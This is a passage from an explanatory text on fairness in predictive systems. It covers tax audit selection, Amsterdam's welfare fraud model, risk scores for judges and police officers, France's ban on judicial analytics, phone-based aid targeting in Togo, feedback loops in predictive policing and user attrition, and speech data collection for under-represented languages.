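Third-party reporting helps explain why the agency looks there. Employers send the IRS a statement of each worker's wages, and a computer compares it with the tax return. The agency estimates that from 2014 to 2016 people misreported about 1% of wage income, compared with 55% of income that third parties rarely report, such as small-business earnings. A wage earner's return therefore has few places left for an error, and government databases can cheaply flag questions about the children. To check a plumber's cash income,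 the agency has to go through the plumber's books.

But the IRS could make a different choice with the same records. Suppose one return has a 60% chance of a $1,000 error and another has a 20% chance of a $20,000 error. A model built to avoid audits that find nothing will pick the first, although its expected yield is $600, against $4,000 for the second. Elzayn and colleagues trained models on audits of randomly chosen returns, which avoids the selective labels problem. They found that looking for the largest total underpayment among returns claiming the tax credit would not have led to more audits of Black claimants. Minimising audits that find nothing, looking only for wrongly claimed credits, or limiting the number of complicated returns audited tended to raise their share of audits.

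Even random audits miss some tax evasion by the very rich. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* that the top 1% fail to report more than 20% of their true income, and that about 6 percentage points of this is sophisticated evasion that ordinary random audits miss. A model trained on those audits would therefore underestimate how much income this group hides.

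In May 2023 the IRS acknowledged that its own early work supported the finding on race. That September it told Congress that it would substantially reduce letter audits of the tax credit and several similar benefits, and change how it selected claims. It also announced audits of 75 of the country's largest partnerships, chosen with the help of AI. Fewer letter audits should narrow the racial gap, because much of the gap arose in those audits. But auditing partnerships takes experienced staff, and the agency lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025.

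Congress can also decide how much business income gets recorded. A 2021 law would have made payment platforms report anyone who received more than $600 a year for goods and services. That requirement was delayed several times before a 2025 law restored the old threshold of more than $20,000 and more than 200 transactions. Supporters reasonably wanted to spare small sellers paperwork, but low-paid employees don't get the same relief from having their income reported.

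### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair model for finding welfare fraud. In June 2025 *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of the model, called Smart Check. It scored people applying for welfare and flagged some applications for closer investigation, a choice caseworkers otherwise made. The city left out nationality and gender, used only 15 characteristics, and chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect. It also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare clients, and the council opposed the project.

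Developers trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations. In the first tests it wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals, so the team reweighted the training data, and the gap in the tests largely disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the model after spending about half a million euros.

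The investigation doesn't establish why the bias changed direction. Real applicants may have differed from the people in the old files. With 1,600 applications, each group also had few enough wrong flags for chance to matter. In addition, the labels covered only people who had been investigated, and reweighting couldn't supply outcomes for the rest.

The model scored only people applying for welfare, and making it perfectly fair between migrants and Dutch nationals would not have changed that. Wrong payments cost public money, and a better model could have spared honest applicants an investigation, which was one of the city's aims. But the Dutch labour inspectorate estimated in 2021 that around 35% of households entitled to basic social assistance didn't claim it. If the law allowed it, a city with income and benefit records could also use a model to look for those households, and send the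 ones with high scores a letter offering money.

### A risk score for judges

Systems that score powerful people are less common. Missing data could explain this, but so could legal protection or the lack of a buyer. In *Studying Up*, Barabas, Doyle and colleagues (2020) take their title from a debate in anthropology about whether researchers should study the powerful as closely as the poor. They apply the idea to American bail hearings, where courts use software to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial, and ask about the judge instead.

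The model predicts a judge's "Failure to Adhere", a play on the usual "Failure to Appear". *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* explains that a judge in the jurisdiction must set bail within 24 hours of an arrest and review the decision if the person is still in jail 24 hours later. The team therefore labelled any bail decision that kept somebody in jail for more than 48 hours as a failure to adhere to the Constitution. This label is also a proxy, because no court had examined the individual detentions and some may have been lawful.

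Courts collect defendants' ages, marital status and schooling, but not judges', so the team found those facts by searching the web. Its best model had an AUROC, the ranking measure used earlier for skin images, of 79%, compared with 66.4% for the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score for defendants. The comparison is weak evidence of which people are more predictable, because the two systems predict different events in different data. Judges' decisions are also probably easier to predict because each judge makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. *Judicial Risk Assessment* calls the model a speculative project, which Agwunobi, Barabas and colleagues built to make a point about the usual scores for defendants.

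The team originally had court records for a study of judges' bail decisions, but the state stopped that study because using its own data to examine judges was too politically risky. The team later reused the records for the model. A state court system is also the natural buyer for such a tool, so in this case the same institution accounts for both the lack of data access and the lack of a customer.

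A related model estimates the risk that the federal sentencing system poses to a defendant. Government Technology's *criminal justice algorithm predicts risk of biased sentencing* reports that the model's makers had to decide what counted as an "especially lengthy" sentence and had only a sample of federal sentences. They replied to critics that the same objections apply to models that score defendants. That is fair, but the objections then count against both kinds of model.

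### France's ban on profiling judges

Many people would pay for predictions about judges in other kinds of cases. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (Mahari and Lera, 2024) lists litigants, law firms, activists, insurers and companies that finance lawsuits. Limited access to data has long held back research on the lower courts, so Mahari and Lera merged several sources to cover 112,312 civil cases and 2,394 federal judges. Plaintiffs won about 25% of the cases. If every judge had the same 25% chance of siding with a plaintiff, about 10% of judges would have stood out by chance at the threshold used, but 38% did.

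Some of those differences come from where and when a judge worked. Mahari and Lera also found that courts assign cases to judges at random, so a judge's choice of cases can't explain the rest. Models that used judges' characteristics and past record, the date and the region predicted the winner 56% to 65% of the time in tests where guessing would give 50%. That accuracy is much more useful to an insurer deciding whether to settle thousands of claims than to somebody with one case.

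American companies already sell such analysis. ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty* notes that the legal publisher LexisNexis bought two of them, Lex Machina in 2015 and Ravel Law in 2017. These products score judges and serve lawyers and clients who can afford a subscription, a group unlikely to include defendants who can't pay bail.

France had the data to score individual judges and buyers for the results, but then made the practice a crime. The dispute began in 2016 with SupraLegem, a free website that analysed French court decisions. *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Verfassungsblog, 2019) reports that an analysis by the site's co-creator Michaël Benesty showed that some judges rejected almost all asylum requests while others rejected few, although the courts distributed cases at random. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, a later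 account by pommedeterresautee, one of the site's two creators, says that they built it to find tax decisions and weren't trying to score judges. The unions that complained had no doubt that it could be used to do so.

Parliament kept judges' names in published rulings but restricted how they may be used. *Amendement n° 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018) forbids reusing the names of judges and court clerks to "evaluate, analyse, compare or predict" their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The sponsors wanted to prevent rankings showing, for example, that one judge was harsher than another or sided more often with women. The ban became law in March 2019.

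Judges had some good reasons to object. A judge who knows that a website publishes individual averages may drift towards the average, and a litigant who knows which judges are lenient may try to choose the court. But this forum shopping is possible only if judges differ, and the ban hides those differences without reducing them. Verfassungsblog argues that the ban covers academic research as well as commercial profiling and violates freedom of expression. Judges also disagreed about removing their names. According to pommedeterresautee, one of their unions, the Syndicat de la magistrature, opposed it because it thought judges shouldn't hide.

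The French legal analytics company Prédictice told ABA Journal that it had 2,000 lawyers among its clients and would probably analyse whole courts instead of individual judges. Court-level analysis still lets a client learn where to expect a harsh ruling, but an asylum seeker can no longer use the tool to show that the outcome depended on which judge heard the case.

Parliament returned to the subject in 2026, when an article in a criminal justice bill would have removed the names of judges and clerks from published rulings altogether. According to an explanatory note on the Assemblée nationale site, the reason was fear of profiling with generative AI. In June the deputies adopted Houlié's *Amendement n° 6* (2026), which deleted the article on the grounds that anonymous rulings would be harder to understand and could weaken the rights of the defence.

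No comparable law forbids a county such as Allegheny to evaluate or predict the behaviour of the parents it scores from records that name them. Judges have a special claim to protection because their independence protects other people, so the comparison is not exact. Judges also have unions that a government commission invited to testify.

### Bankers and police officers

In 2017 Brian Clifton, Sam Lavigne and Francis Tseng published White Collar Crime Risk Zones in the magazine *The New Inquiry*. It imitates the maps police use to predict street crime, but its hot spots are places where financial crime is likely, such as Lower Manhattan. The three trained it on cases since 1964 from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers, and reported an accuracy of 90.12%. To parody software that predicts criminality from faces, they also blended the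 profile photographs of 7,000 executives into the face of one average suspect.

The accuracy figure means little and was probably part of the joke, since financial offences happen where financial firms are. Regulators' cases also reflect where regulators looked, and real police maps have the same problem. But the project does show that neither missing data nor the law prevents anyone from building such a system. No police department wanted to send patrols to look for fraud in office towers, and it's unclear what a patrol would do there.

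Finance also has many predictive systems, so the rich don't entirely escape scoring. FINRA's software searches billions of orders and trades a day for signs of manipulation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, looks for traders with suspiciously good timing before company announcements. These systems mostly start from a transaction, and a suspicious one leads to questions about that trade, whereas the Allegheny score starts from a family and uses its history in several unrelated public services.

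Systems that score police officers are closer to the Allegheny case, because police departments keep long records on each officer. Many departments have early intervention systems, which flag an officer after, for example, a certain number of complaints in a few months. Carton, Helsby and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events*, worked with the police in Charlotte, North Carolina, to replace such rules with a model trained on the department's own data. Compared with the existing system, the model correctly flagged about 12% more officers who later had a harmful incident and wrongly flagged about 32% fewer officers.

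Officers who make more arrests will attract more complaints, so a model that predicts police misconduct might only identify busy officers. *Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) tested this with records from Chicago and found that misconduct was partly predictable, and that the predicted risk didn't merely reflect how active an officer was or errors in the complaint data.

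A city that pays to settle lawsuits has a reason to want these predictions, and at least one company sells them to police departments. Legal protection and reluctance inside departments better explain the slow spread. New York State kept police disciplinary records confidential until 2020, and union contracts in many American cities require departments to disregard or erase old complaints. By contrast, the Allegheny variables record whether a parent has *ever* been in a county system.

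A flagged officer usually gets counselling, training or a talk with a supervisor. Some of this is sensible, because predictions are often wrong and an officer who has done nothing wrong shouldn't be punished for a score. The system then serves the officer as well as scoring them. Allegheny County also says it wants to offer help, but a parent who opens the door to an investigator is talking to an agency that can take their children away.

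### Togo's cash payments

Poor people can also benefit from being scored, even where conventional records are scarce. When Togo imposed a lockdown in 2020, the government wanted to send emergency payments to the poorest of its 8 million people, but it had no data on individual poverty. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (Soman, Aiken and colleagues, 2022) describes how the government chose whom to pay. Satellite images helped identify the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, or local districts. Researchers then surveyed some phone users about their living standards and trained a model to predict those answers from phone records. The government used the predictions to choose about 60,000 people and paid them through their phones.

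The method had come from a study in Afghanistan, *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2020). Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues turned each person's calls, texts and purchases of phone credit into 797 measures, such as the average length of a call and the number of phone masts the person used. A poor subscriber may have no tax file or bank account but months of calls, so the phone records were more detailed than any government survey could be.

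The main evaluation, *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022), found that the phone method left out 4% to 21% fewer of the poorest people than paying everyone in selected areas, a simpler option available to the government. It left out 9% to 35% more than methods that require a full register of households, which Togo didn't have. Although the phone method was the best one available, it missed roughly half of the people poor enough to qualify.

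The model also worked better in some regions than others. Soman and colleagues tried to fix this in simulations with a 2018 survey of 4,595 households. They directed each new round of interviews to the regions where the model did worst, or to the people whose predictions were least certain. Neither approach did appreciably better than picking households at random, apparently because the regions didn't need very different models or because more interviews couldn't supply information missing from the phone records. In this case, the result qualifies the earlier argument for oversampling badly served groups.

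The model's accuracy does not help somebody without a phone. The 2022 evaluation estimated that about 65% of individuals and 85% of households in Togo owned one. A person could register with a SIM card in a borrowed phone, but a new card had no call history on which to base a prediction. Sharing a phone causes a similar problem because the data then mix several adults' habits.

In the Afghan villages studied, 28% of the poorest households had no phone, compared with 12% of the others, so the poorest were more likely to be missing from the data. Aiken and colleagues found that the method did badly if the programme excluded households without phones, but stayed accurate if the programme treated having no phone as a sign of extreme poverty and put those households first. That requires some way of finding them, such as visiting the village, and would give people a reason to hide their phones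 once they learned the rule.

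## How gaps widen, persist or close over time

People change the data that the next model will learn from when they hide their phones to qualify for aid, or give up on a service that works badly for them. If a speech recogniser keeps misunderstanding an accent, some speakers stop using it, the company collects fewer recordings of that accent, and the next version may understand it even less well. This process is called disparity amplification. Predictions affect future data in other ways too. A lender doesn't find out whether the people it turns away would have repaid, and police record more crime where they patrol.

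### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe a service whose developer retrains the model in every round on whoever is still using it. The number of users in group k changes by the rule

λ_k(t+1) = λ_k(t) · ν(R_k) + b_k,

where λ_k(t) is the expected number of users in round t, R_k is the group's error under the current model, ν is the fraction of users who stay at that level of error, and b_k is the number of newcomers. The group's share of the next training set is its λ divided by the total for all groups.

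Suppose a service has 800 users from group A and 200 from group B, and that 80 new users from A and 20 from B join each round. Suppose also that each group's error rate is half the other group's share of the data, and that the fraction of a group's users who leave each round equals its error rate. In the first round, B's error rate is 40%, so 80 of its 200 users leave and 20 join. A's error rate is 10%, so 80 of its 800 users also leave, but 80 join.

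| Round | Users in A | Users in B | B's share | Error for A | Error for B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 200 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 16.0% |
| 1 | 800 | 140 | 14.9% | 7.4% | 42.6% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 820 | 100 | 10.9% | 5.5% | 44.5% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 856 | 76 | 8.1% | 4.1% | 45.9% | 7.5% |

Group B never disappears, because 20 new people try the service every round. It eventually settles near 40 people while group A keeps growing. The average error falls by more than half in three rounds, so a company that watches only the average would think the service was improving for everyone.

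### Why two equal groups can drift apart

Hashimoto and colleagues show that a gap can open even without the head start that A had in that example. In their simulation, two groups begin with 1,000 users each and gain 1,000 newcomers each per round. The model has to separate two kinds of cases with a straight line. One line works well for both groups, but the best line for either group alone is right only half the time for the other. At first, accuracy is high and similar for both. Then chance gives one group slightly more users, the line shifts to fit that group better, and more of its members stay. After 500 rounds, the data contain almost nobody from the other group.

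"Almost nobody" refers to the group's share of users. Under these rules, a group with a 50% error rate settles at 2,000 users, while a group with no errors would have about 500,000 after 500 rounds.

A simpler case from the same paper shows when equality is unstable. Everyone in one group needs the answer −1, everyone in the other needs +1, and the software gives all users the same number, the average of what they need. Each user's error is the squared distance between that number and the answer they need, and a fraction e^(−error) of users stay. When the groups are the same size, the software answers 0, everyone's error is 1, and 37% stay.

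If one group's share rises to 51%, it is one point above an equal split. Newcomers arrive in equal numbers from each group and most old users leave, which alone would cut that lead to 0.37 points by the next round. But the lead also moves the model's answer towards the larger group, which then keeps more of its members, and this adds about 0.74 points. The lead therefore grows to about 1.1 points. If newcomers reduced the lead faster than the model added to it, the groups would gradually return to equal size.

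Instability is more likely when improving the model for one group makes it much worse for the other, and when small increases in error drive many users away. High turnover makes instability less likely. If the software could give the two groups different answers, a small lead for one group would do no harm.

### Robust training and an autocomplete test

Hashimoto and colleagues propose a form of distributionally robust optimisation that, unlike the worst-group training described earlier, doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. It ignores every case whose error is below a cutoff η and minimises the average of

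(error − η)²

over the rest, with zeros for the ignored cases. A badly served group supplies many of the large errors, so it gets extra weight. In the simulation with two equal groups, this kept accuracy at about 80%. The paper also proves that a group's share can't fall below a chosen minimum if the group starts above it, supplies enough of the newcomers and has a low enough error in each round. The method has an awkward weakness, though. Mislabelled and malicious records also produce large errors, and it gives them extra weight too.

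The researchers used 366,361 tweets in African-American English and standard American English to build keyboards that suggest the next word. They paid 1,000 people to retype ten tweets in one dialect or the other, then asked how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the keyboard. For African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the keyboard from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for standard American English.

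The difference in retention compounds over time. If the same number of newcomers joins each round, a group that keeps 70% of its users per round levels off at 3.3 times that number, while one that keeps 85% levels off at 6.7 times. But these later rounds were simulated from survey answers. The participants had no real service to leave, and those who retyped tweets in a dialect didn't necessarily speak it.

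### Fairness rules that equalise the wrong thing

Some common rules that require equal treatment in every round can widen the gap they are meant to prevent, as Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) show in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*. In their main case, software approves everyone who scores above a cutoff, which can differ by group. Without a fairness rule, each group gets the cutoff that minimises its own error, however small the group is. A rule that requires equal approval rates links the two cutoffs, so they have to be a compromise between the groups, and the larger group counts for more. Requiring one cutoff for everyone, or equal rates of mistaken approval, has the same effect.

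If users leave because of errors, Zhang and colleagues prove that under any of these three rules a group that starts to lose share goes on losing it. The ratio of the groups' sizes approaches

(β_A ÷ β_B) × (1 − π_B) ÷ (1 − π_A),

where β is a group's number of newcomers per round and π is the fraction of its users who stay. With equal numbers of newcomers, if 90% of A and 80% of B stay each round, A ends up twice as large as B. A rule that equalises error also equalises departures, so the ratio returns to that of the newcomers.

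That remedy works only if people leave because of errors. Loan applicants may care more about being approved, and two groups can have the same error rate but very different approval rates. A developer therefore needs to know why users leave before choosing a rule. Zhang and colleagues had no data on users' reasons either. They tested the theory on artificial data and on the American census records used earlier, and had to assume how people would respond. Their result also concerns group sizes, not welfare, and a developer could equalise errors by serving the larger group worse.

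### When a refusal prevents a record

The selective labels problem can also make it much harder for a lender to discover overestimates of risk than underestimates. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%. Some applicants with thin files have a true risk of 8%, but the model predicts 12%. The lender refuses them all, sees no repayments, and has no reason to change the prediction. If the model instead predicted 8% for applicants whose true risk was 12%, the lender would make the loans, lose money and correct the model.

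This loop can keep a gap open indefinitely without widening it. Approving more people creates the missing records, but some will be bad. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which a fairness rule led a lender to approve more high-risk applicants from one group. Many defaulted, which lowered their scores and made the group look riskier in the next round.

### When patrols create the records

Police records depend partly on where officers go. PredPol, one of the best-known crime prediction programs in the United States, divided a city into small squares and used past crime records to choose the squares that officers should patrol. For each square n it estimated

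predicted crime rate = μ_n + Σ θω · e^(−ω × time since the crime),

where μ_n is the square's long-run rate and the sum covers its recorded crimes. Each of these raises the prediction for a while, by an amount that depends on θ and fades at a speed set by ω. A crime that nobody records adds nothing.

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published version of this algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police records, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city. Estimated use was spread across Oakland, but recorded crimes were concentrated around West Oakland and Fruitvale, two mostly non-white, low-income areas. The algorithm would have sent patrols to much the same places, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Isaac (2018) gives a fuller account in *Human in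 the Loop*.

That result shows that the software reproduced an existing bias. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which patrols had a 20% chance each day of discovering additional crimes in a targeted square. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the squares it had already chosen. Lum notes in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that this finding doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use, which critics had questioned because people don't always take drugs at home.

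In *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing*, PredPol told Mic that it excluded drug crimes from its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Isaac replies that a lobbyist for the company had listed drug crime among its predictions in emails to San Francisco police. The company's objection still has some merit, since a burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. But Isaac cites a study of American surveys from 1973 to 2005 in which victims had reported only 32% of property crimes to the police.

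*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing as an urn of red and black balls, which stand for recorded crimes in two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching neighbourhood, and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When the true crime rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols is random, with odds that depend on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so the police never learn that the rates are equal.

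Now suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to the first neighbourhood and 11% in the second. In proportion to crime, the second should get 52.4% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually gets all of them. Starting from an even split, 52.4% of new records come from the second neighbourhood, which matches its share of crime. But once 52.4% of patrols go there, it supplies 54.8% of new records, because officers visit it more often and are also more likely to find a crime on each visit.

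This drift can take a very long time. By a rough calculation, if the urn starts with 100 records from each neighbourhood, police would have to record more than 8,000 crimes in the second neighbourhood before the first neighbourhood's share of patrols fell to 40%. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or the software discards old records. In a simulation using Oakland figures, where each record had a 1% chance of disappearing per round, practically every patrol went to the neighbourhood with the most recorded crime after 1,000 days. Its correct share was 56.7% or 61.0%, depending on which neighbourhood it was paired with.

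Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they don't require an officer to be there. If reports match true crime and carry half the weight, the paper's formula gives the second neighbourhood 53.6% of patrols in the 10% and 11% example, only slightly more than it should get. But when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself, feedback remained a problem even with many reports.

One way to correct for uneven patrols is to have the software discard some of the crimes that officers discover. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but 90% of patrols go to the first, so officers record 90 crimes there and 10 in the second. The software discards 90% of the first neighbourhood's records and 10% of the second's, which leaves nine from each. This works if officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. It can't correct for officers who overlook offences in one area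 and make arrests for them in another.

Simulations of whole cities give more mixed results. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. The study simulated 300 days of patrols in eight settings. Both approaches produced feedback. PredPol's method had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods in five of the eight settings, and in some cases the bias was towards over-policing white neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues conclude that predictive policing was fairer at first but amplified bias faster. Whether it amplified bias faster depends on the measure, because a hot-spot method using only the last month's crimes had the fastest-growing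 racial gap in police presence in most settings.

### What police departments' own data show

There is less evidence from departments that have used the software. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports on a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Officers received a daily map of 20 target squares, and each day was randomly assigned to have either an algorithm or a human analyst choose them. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests were about twice as common in the algorithm's squares, but more crime occurred there too, and arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

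This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't immediately make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did, but it doesn't show that the analysts' maps were fair. The trial also couldn't easily detect a feedback loop that builds up slowly, because it lasted less than a year in each division and alternated between the two methods. The algorithm also learned from reported burglaries and car thefts, where feedback should be weakest. The Markup (2021) describes the research as the work of PredPol's founders.

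*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) gives a clearer view of the loop in another American police department, which covered more than a million people and added two kinds of burglary to PredPol's inputs in November 2019. The software kept choosing squares by the old method in the background, but officers no longer saw those choices, so Jabri could compare similar squares with and without the extra patrols. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 squares, and there was weaker evidence that they increased recorded traffic incidents. They also widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violent crime and for traffic incidents.

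When patrols deter burglary in a grid square, fewer burglaries are recorded there, so the model lowers its prediction for that square and officers are sent elsewhere. A model trained on burglaries may limit its own feedback in this way. One trained on traffic incidents could amplify it, because officers record more incidents wherever they patrol. The urn model leaves out deterrence, so it describes drug possession and traffic offences better than burglary.

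The Markup obtained the predictions PredPol delivered to police departments and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it didn't. This shows who was targeted, but not whether the differences grew. Gizmodo's *Crime prediction software promised to be free of biases* explains that it was impossible to know for certain whether officers followed the predictions or whether a prediction led to any particular stop or arrest.

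Recent work has added more simulation than field evidence. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for analysing fairness over long periods, simulates crimes to test the feedback loop in policing. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, lists feedback among the risks of mapping crime hot spots, but relies on the earlier research for that point.

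### What can close a gap

Public audits can give a company a reason to reduce its errors on a group even when few of the group's members are customers, as the face-recognition audits probably did. Auditors could test that software on photographs they supplied themselves. Checking for feedback in policing is harder because it also requires records of where officers went and what they did there.

Competitors can help because people who leave one service may join another. In the invented example above, about 184 members of group B leave in three rounds, more than twice as many as remain. A rival that attracted them would have training data mostly from group B, but the dataset would still be small, and the rival would need enough revenue to cover the cost of building the product. Specialisation is therefore more plausible for a large or wealthy group. For example, several Chinese face-recognition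 algorithms did unusually well on East Asian faces.

Lenders also have a reason to wait for someone else to lend first to people with thin credit files. The first lender bears the losses from defaults, but once the good borrowers have a record, every other lender can see it and offer them cheaper loans. In policing, residents have no competitor to switch to.

Training on other groups' data can lower a system's error for a group even as that group's numbers shrink. If a speech recogniser learns from majority speakers how to handle background noise, it also works better for minority speakers, and fewer of them stop using it. The benefit is probably uneven, since newer models translate Quechua much better than older ones did but Kinyarwanda no better. New Quechua text may explain part of that difference.

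Public data collection can break all three loops if it samples people independently of the system's earlier decisions. A household survey can reach people who have stopped using a service, people whom every lender has refused, and people who live on streets that police never patrol. The health survey used in the Oakland study did this for drug use, and random tax audits do it for unpaid tax. But the collection has to continue, because a model retrained after it stops will again depend on records that its own predictions helped create.

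## Collecting more data: what it fixes and what it costs

Collecting records costs money, takes people's time, and leaves the people recorded more exposed. Targeted collection gathers extra data from one badly served group instead of from everybody. It makes sense when the label measures what matters, the system's errors on that group come from having too few of its records, and the group's members want the system.

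To check the first condition, a developer has to think about what the label means. They can check the second by plotting the group's error against the number of its records, as described earlier. No dataset can settle the third, so somebody has to ask members of the group, who may disagree. Some systems from earlier sections meet one condition but not another, though the answers are rough judgements.

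| System | Valid label? | Does scarcity cause the errors? | Does the group want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-cancer detection | Yes, with biopsies | Partly | Probably |
| Ranking patients by future spending | No | No | Yes, with a better label |
| Speech recognition in a small language | Yes | Largely | Often, depending on who controls it |
| Police searches by face | Yes | Partly | Many members object |

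### Whether it pays to choose whom to interview

Even when all three conditions hold, somebody has to decide whom to record. In the Togo simulations described earlier, Soman and colleagues found that deliberate strategies for choosing households were no better than random selection. The model predicted each household's daily consumption per person. The researchers set aside 1,149 households for testing and treated the other 3,446 as not yet interviewed. In each round, they revealed the consumption of some of these households, retrained the model and chose the next ones to reveal. They ran each strategy 50 times.

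Two strategies prioritised households with uncertain predictions. The model averaged the predictions of many decision trees, and one strategy prioritised households on which the trees disagreed. The other prioritised households whose estimated chance of living on less than $1.90 a day was close to 50%. Three more strategies prioritised whole regions: those with the lowest accuracy, those with the largest squared error, or those where the model classified too few people as poor.

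None of the five helped even the worst-served region much. Favouring households the trees disagreed on raised precision, the share of selected people who were actually poor, by about 1%. But it reduced the number of poor people selected, which matters more when the purpose is to send them money.

The result is a good reason to start with an ordinary random survey, but it doesn't show that targeting is useless. Other groups may differ from one another more than Togo's regions do. Every simulated interview cost the same, although remote villages cost more to reach than towns. The experiment also drew only on households that the 2018 survey had already reached, so it couldn't measure much of the value of targeted collection, which lies in finding people no survey has reached.

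### Collecting speech in India and Rwanda

The largest current efforts to collect more data focus on languages. On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations announced a shared goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. The signatories, listed in the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, along with African and Indian groups that already collect language data.

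The Associated Press' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026) gives an example of what could go wrong without such data. When a pregnant Malawian woman says her water has broken, a model might translate this as her having "thrown away water". Any speaker of her language would know the correct translation, the model needs more data in that language, and the woman would presumably want it to understand her.

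The agreement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, promises to collect data with consent, open non-proprietary data to every builder, and return value to communities through local ownership. It does not set a budget or say how many hours of speech will be recorded. The coalition plans to work out its governance over the coming year, so nobody can yet say who will own the recordings. Success is also hard to define, since a chatbot may answer in a language without answering well. The agreement acknowledges that people also need electricity, internet connections and cheap devices. These seem to explain more of the gap in AI use between countries than language does.

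Project Vaani, run by the Indian Institute of Science and the technology centre ARTPARK and funded by Google, is much further along. It aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech from about a million people in all 773 districts of India. Speakers describe pictures in their own words instead of reading sentences aloud, so the recordings contain ordinary speech.

In *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India*, Project Vaani reports that by mid-2025 it had 21,488 hours of audio from about 112,000 people, or about eleven minutes each. Only 835 of those hours had transcripts, so developers can use the rest for early training but not for testing.

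The project samples places instead of languages, because speech in India changes gradually from one district to the next. This brings in languages that a planner working from a list might have missed, but it collects very little speech in small ones. Hindi accounts for about 49% of the hours when the state totals are added up. Duruwa, which had some 18,000 speakers in the state of Odisha at the census, has about half an hour. The site's count of 86 languages is slightly too high, because it lists Odia and Oriya separately, though they are two spellings of the same name.

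In Rwanda, volunteers have recorded more than 2,000 hours of Kinyarwanda through Common Voice, a Mozilla Foundation project. The Rwandan organisation Digital Umuganda recruited many of them. The volunteers read sentences aloud and other volunteers check the recordings, so every clip comes with its text. Only about a thousand people supplied those hours, an average of two each. Vaani therefore has far better coverage of speakers, but the Rwandan collection has more speech from each person and better labels.

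### When collection goes wrong

In October 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that workers for Randstad, a staffing contractor, had collected face scans for Google, which wanted the face-unlock feature of its Pixel 4 phone to work on darker skin. Some of them told the newspaper that supervisors had sent them to find homeless people in Atlanta, who seemed unlikely to talk to journalists. The workers offered $5 gift cards, and some said they had orders to rush people through the consent form or describe the scan as a game. Google suspended the work and opened an investigation, but defended its aim of making the feature work for everyone.

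The aim was reasonable and the shortage of dark-skinned faces was real, but a company can address it without tricking anybody. In 2021 Facebook released Casual Conversations, a set of videos of 3,011 paid participants who stated their own age and gender and agreed to let researchers use the recordings to test AI systems. Open recruitment costs more than a $5 gift card, which is probably why a contractor under pressure to fill a quota might avoid it.

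Even genuine consent has limits. A speaker who regrets contributing to an open collection can ask the organisers to delete the recording, but can't retrieve copies others have downloaded. An open licence also permits uses the speaker may not have imagined, such as training software to identify people by their accent. Creative Commons licences, the standard licences for open data, deal mainly with copyright and do little to protect a speaker's privacy.

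Some people object to making the system more accurate. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the programmer Nabil Hassein responded to the campaign for more dark-skinned faces in training data. Hassein argued that Black people have no reason to help the police recognise them more easily, and considered a system that worked a greater threat than the existing errors.

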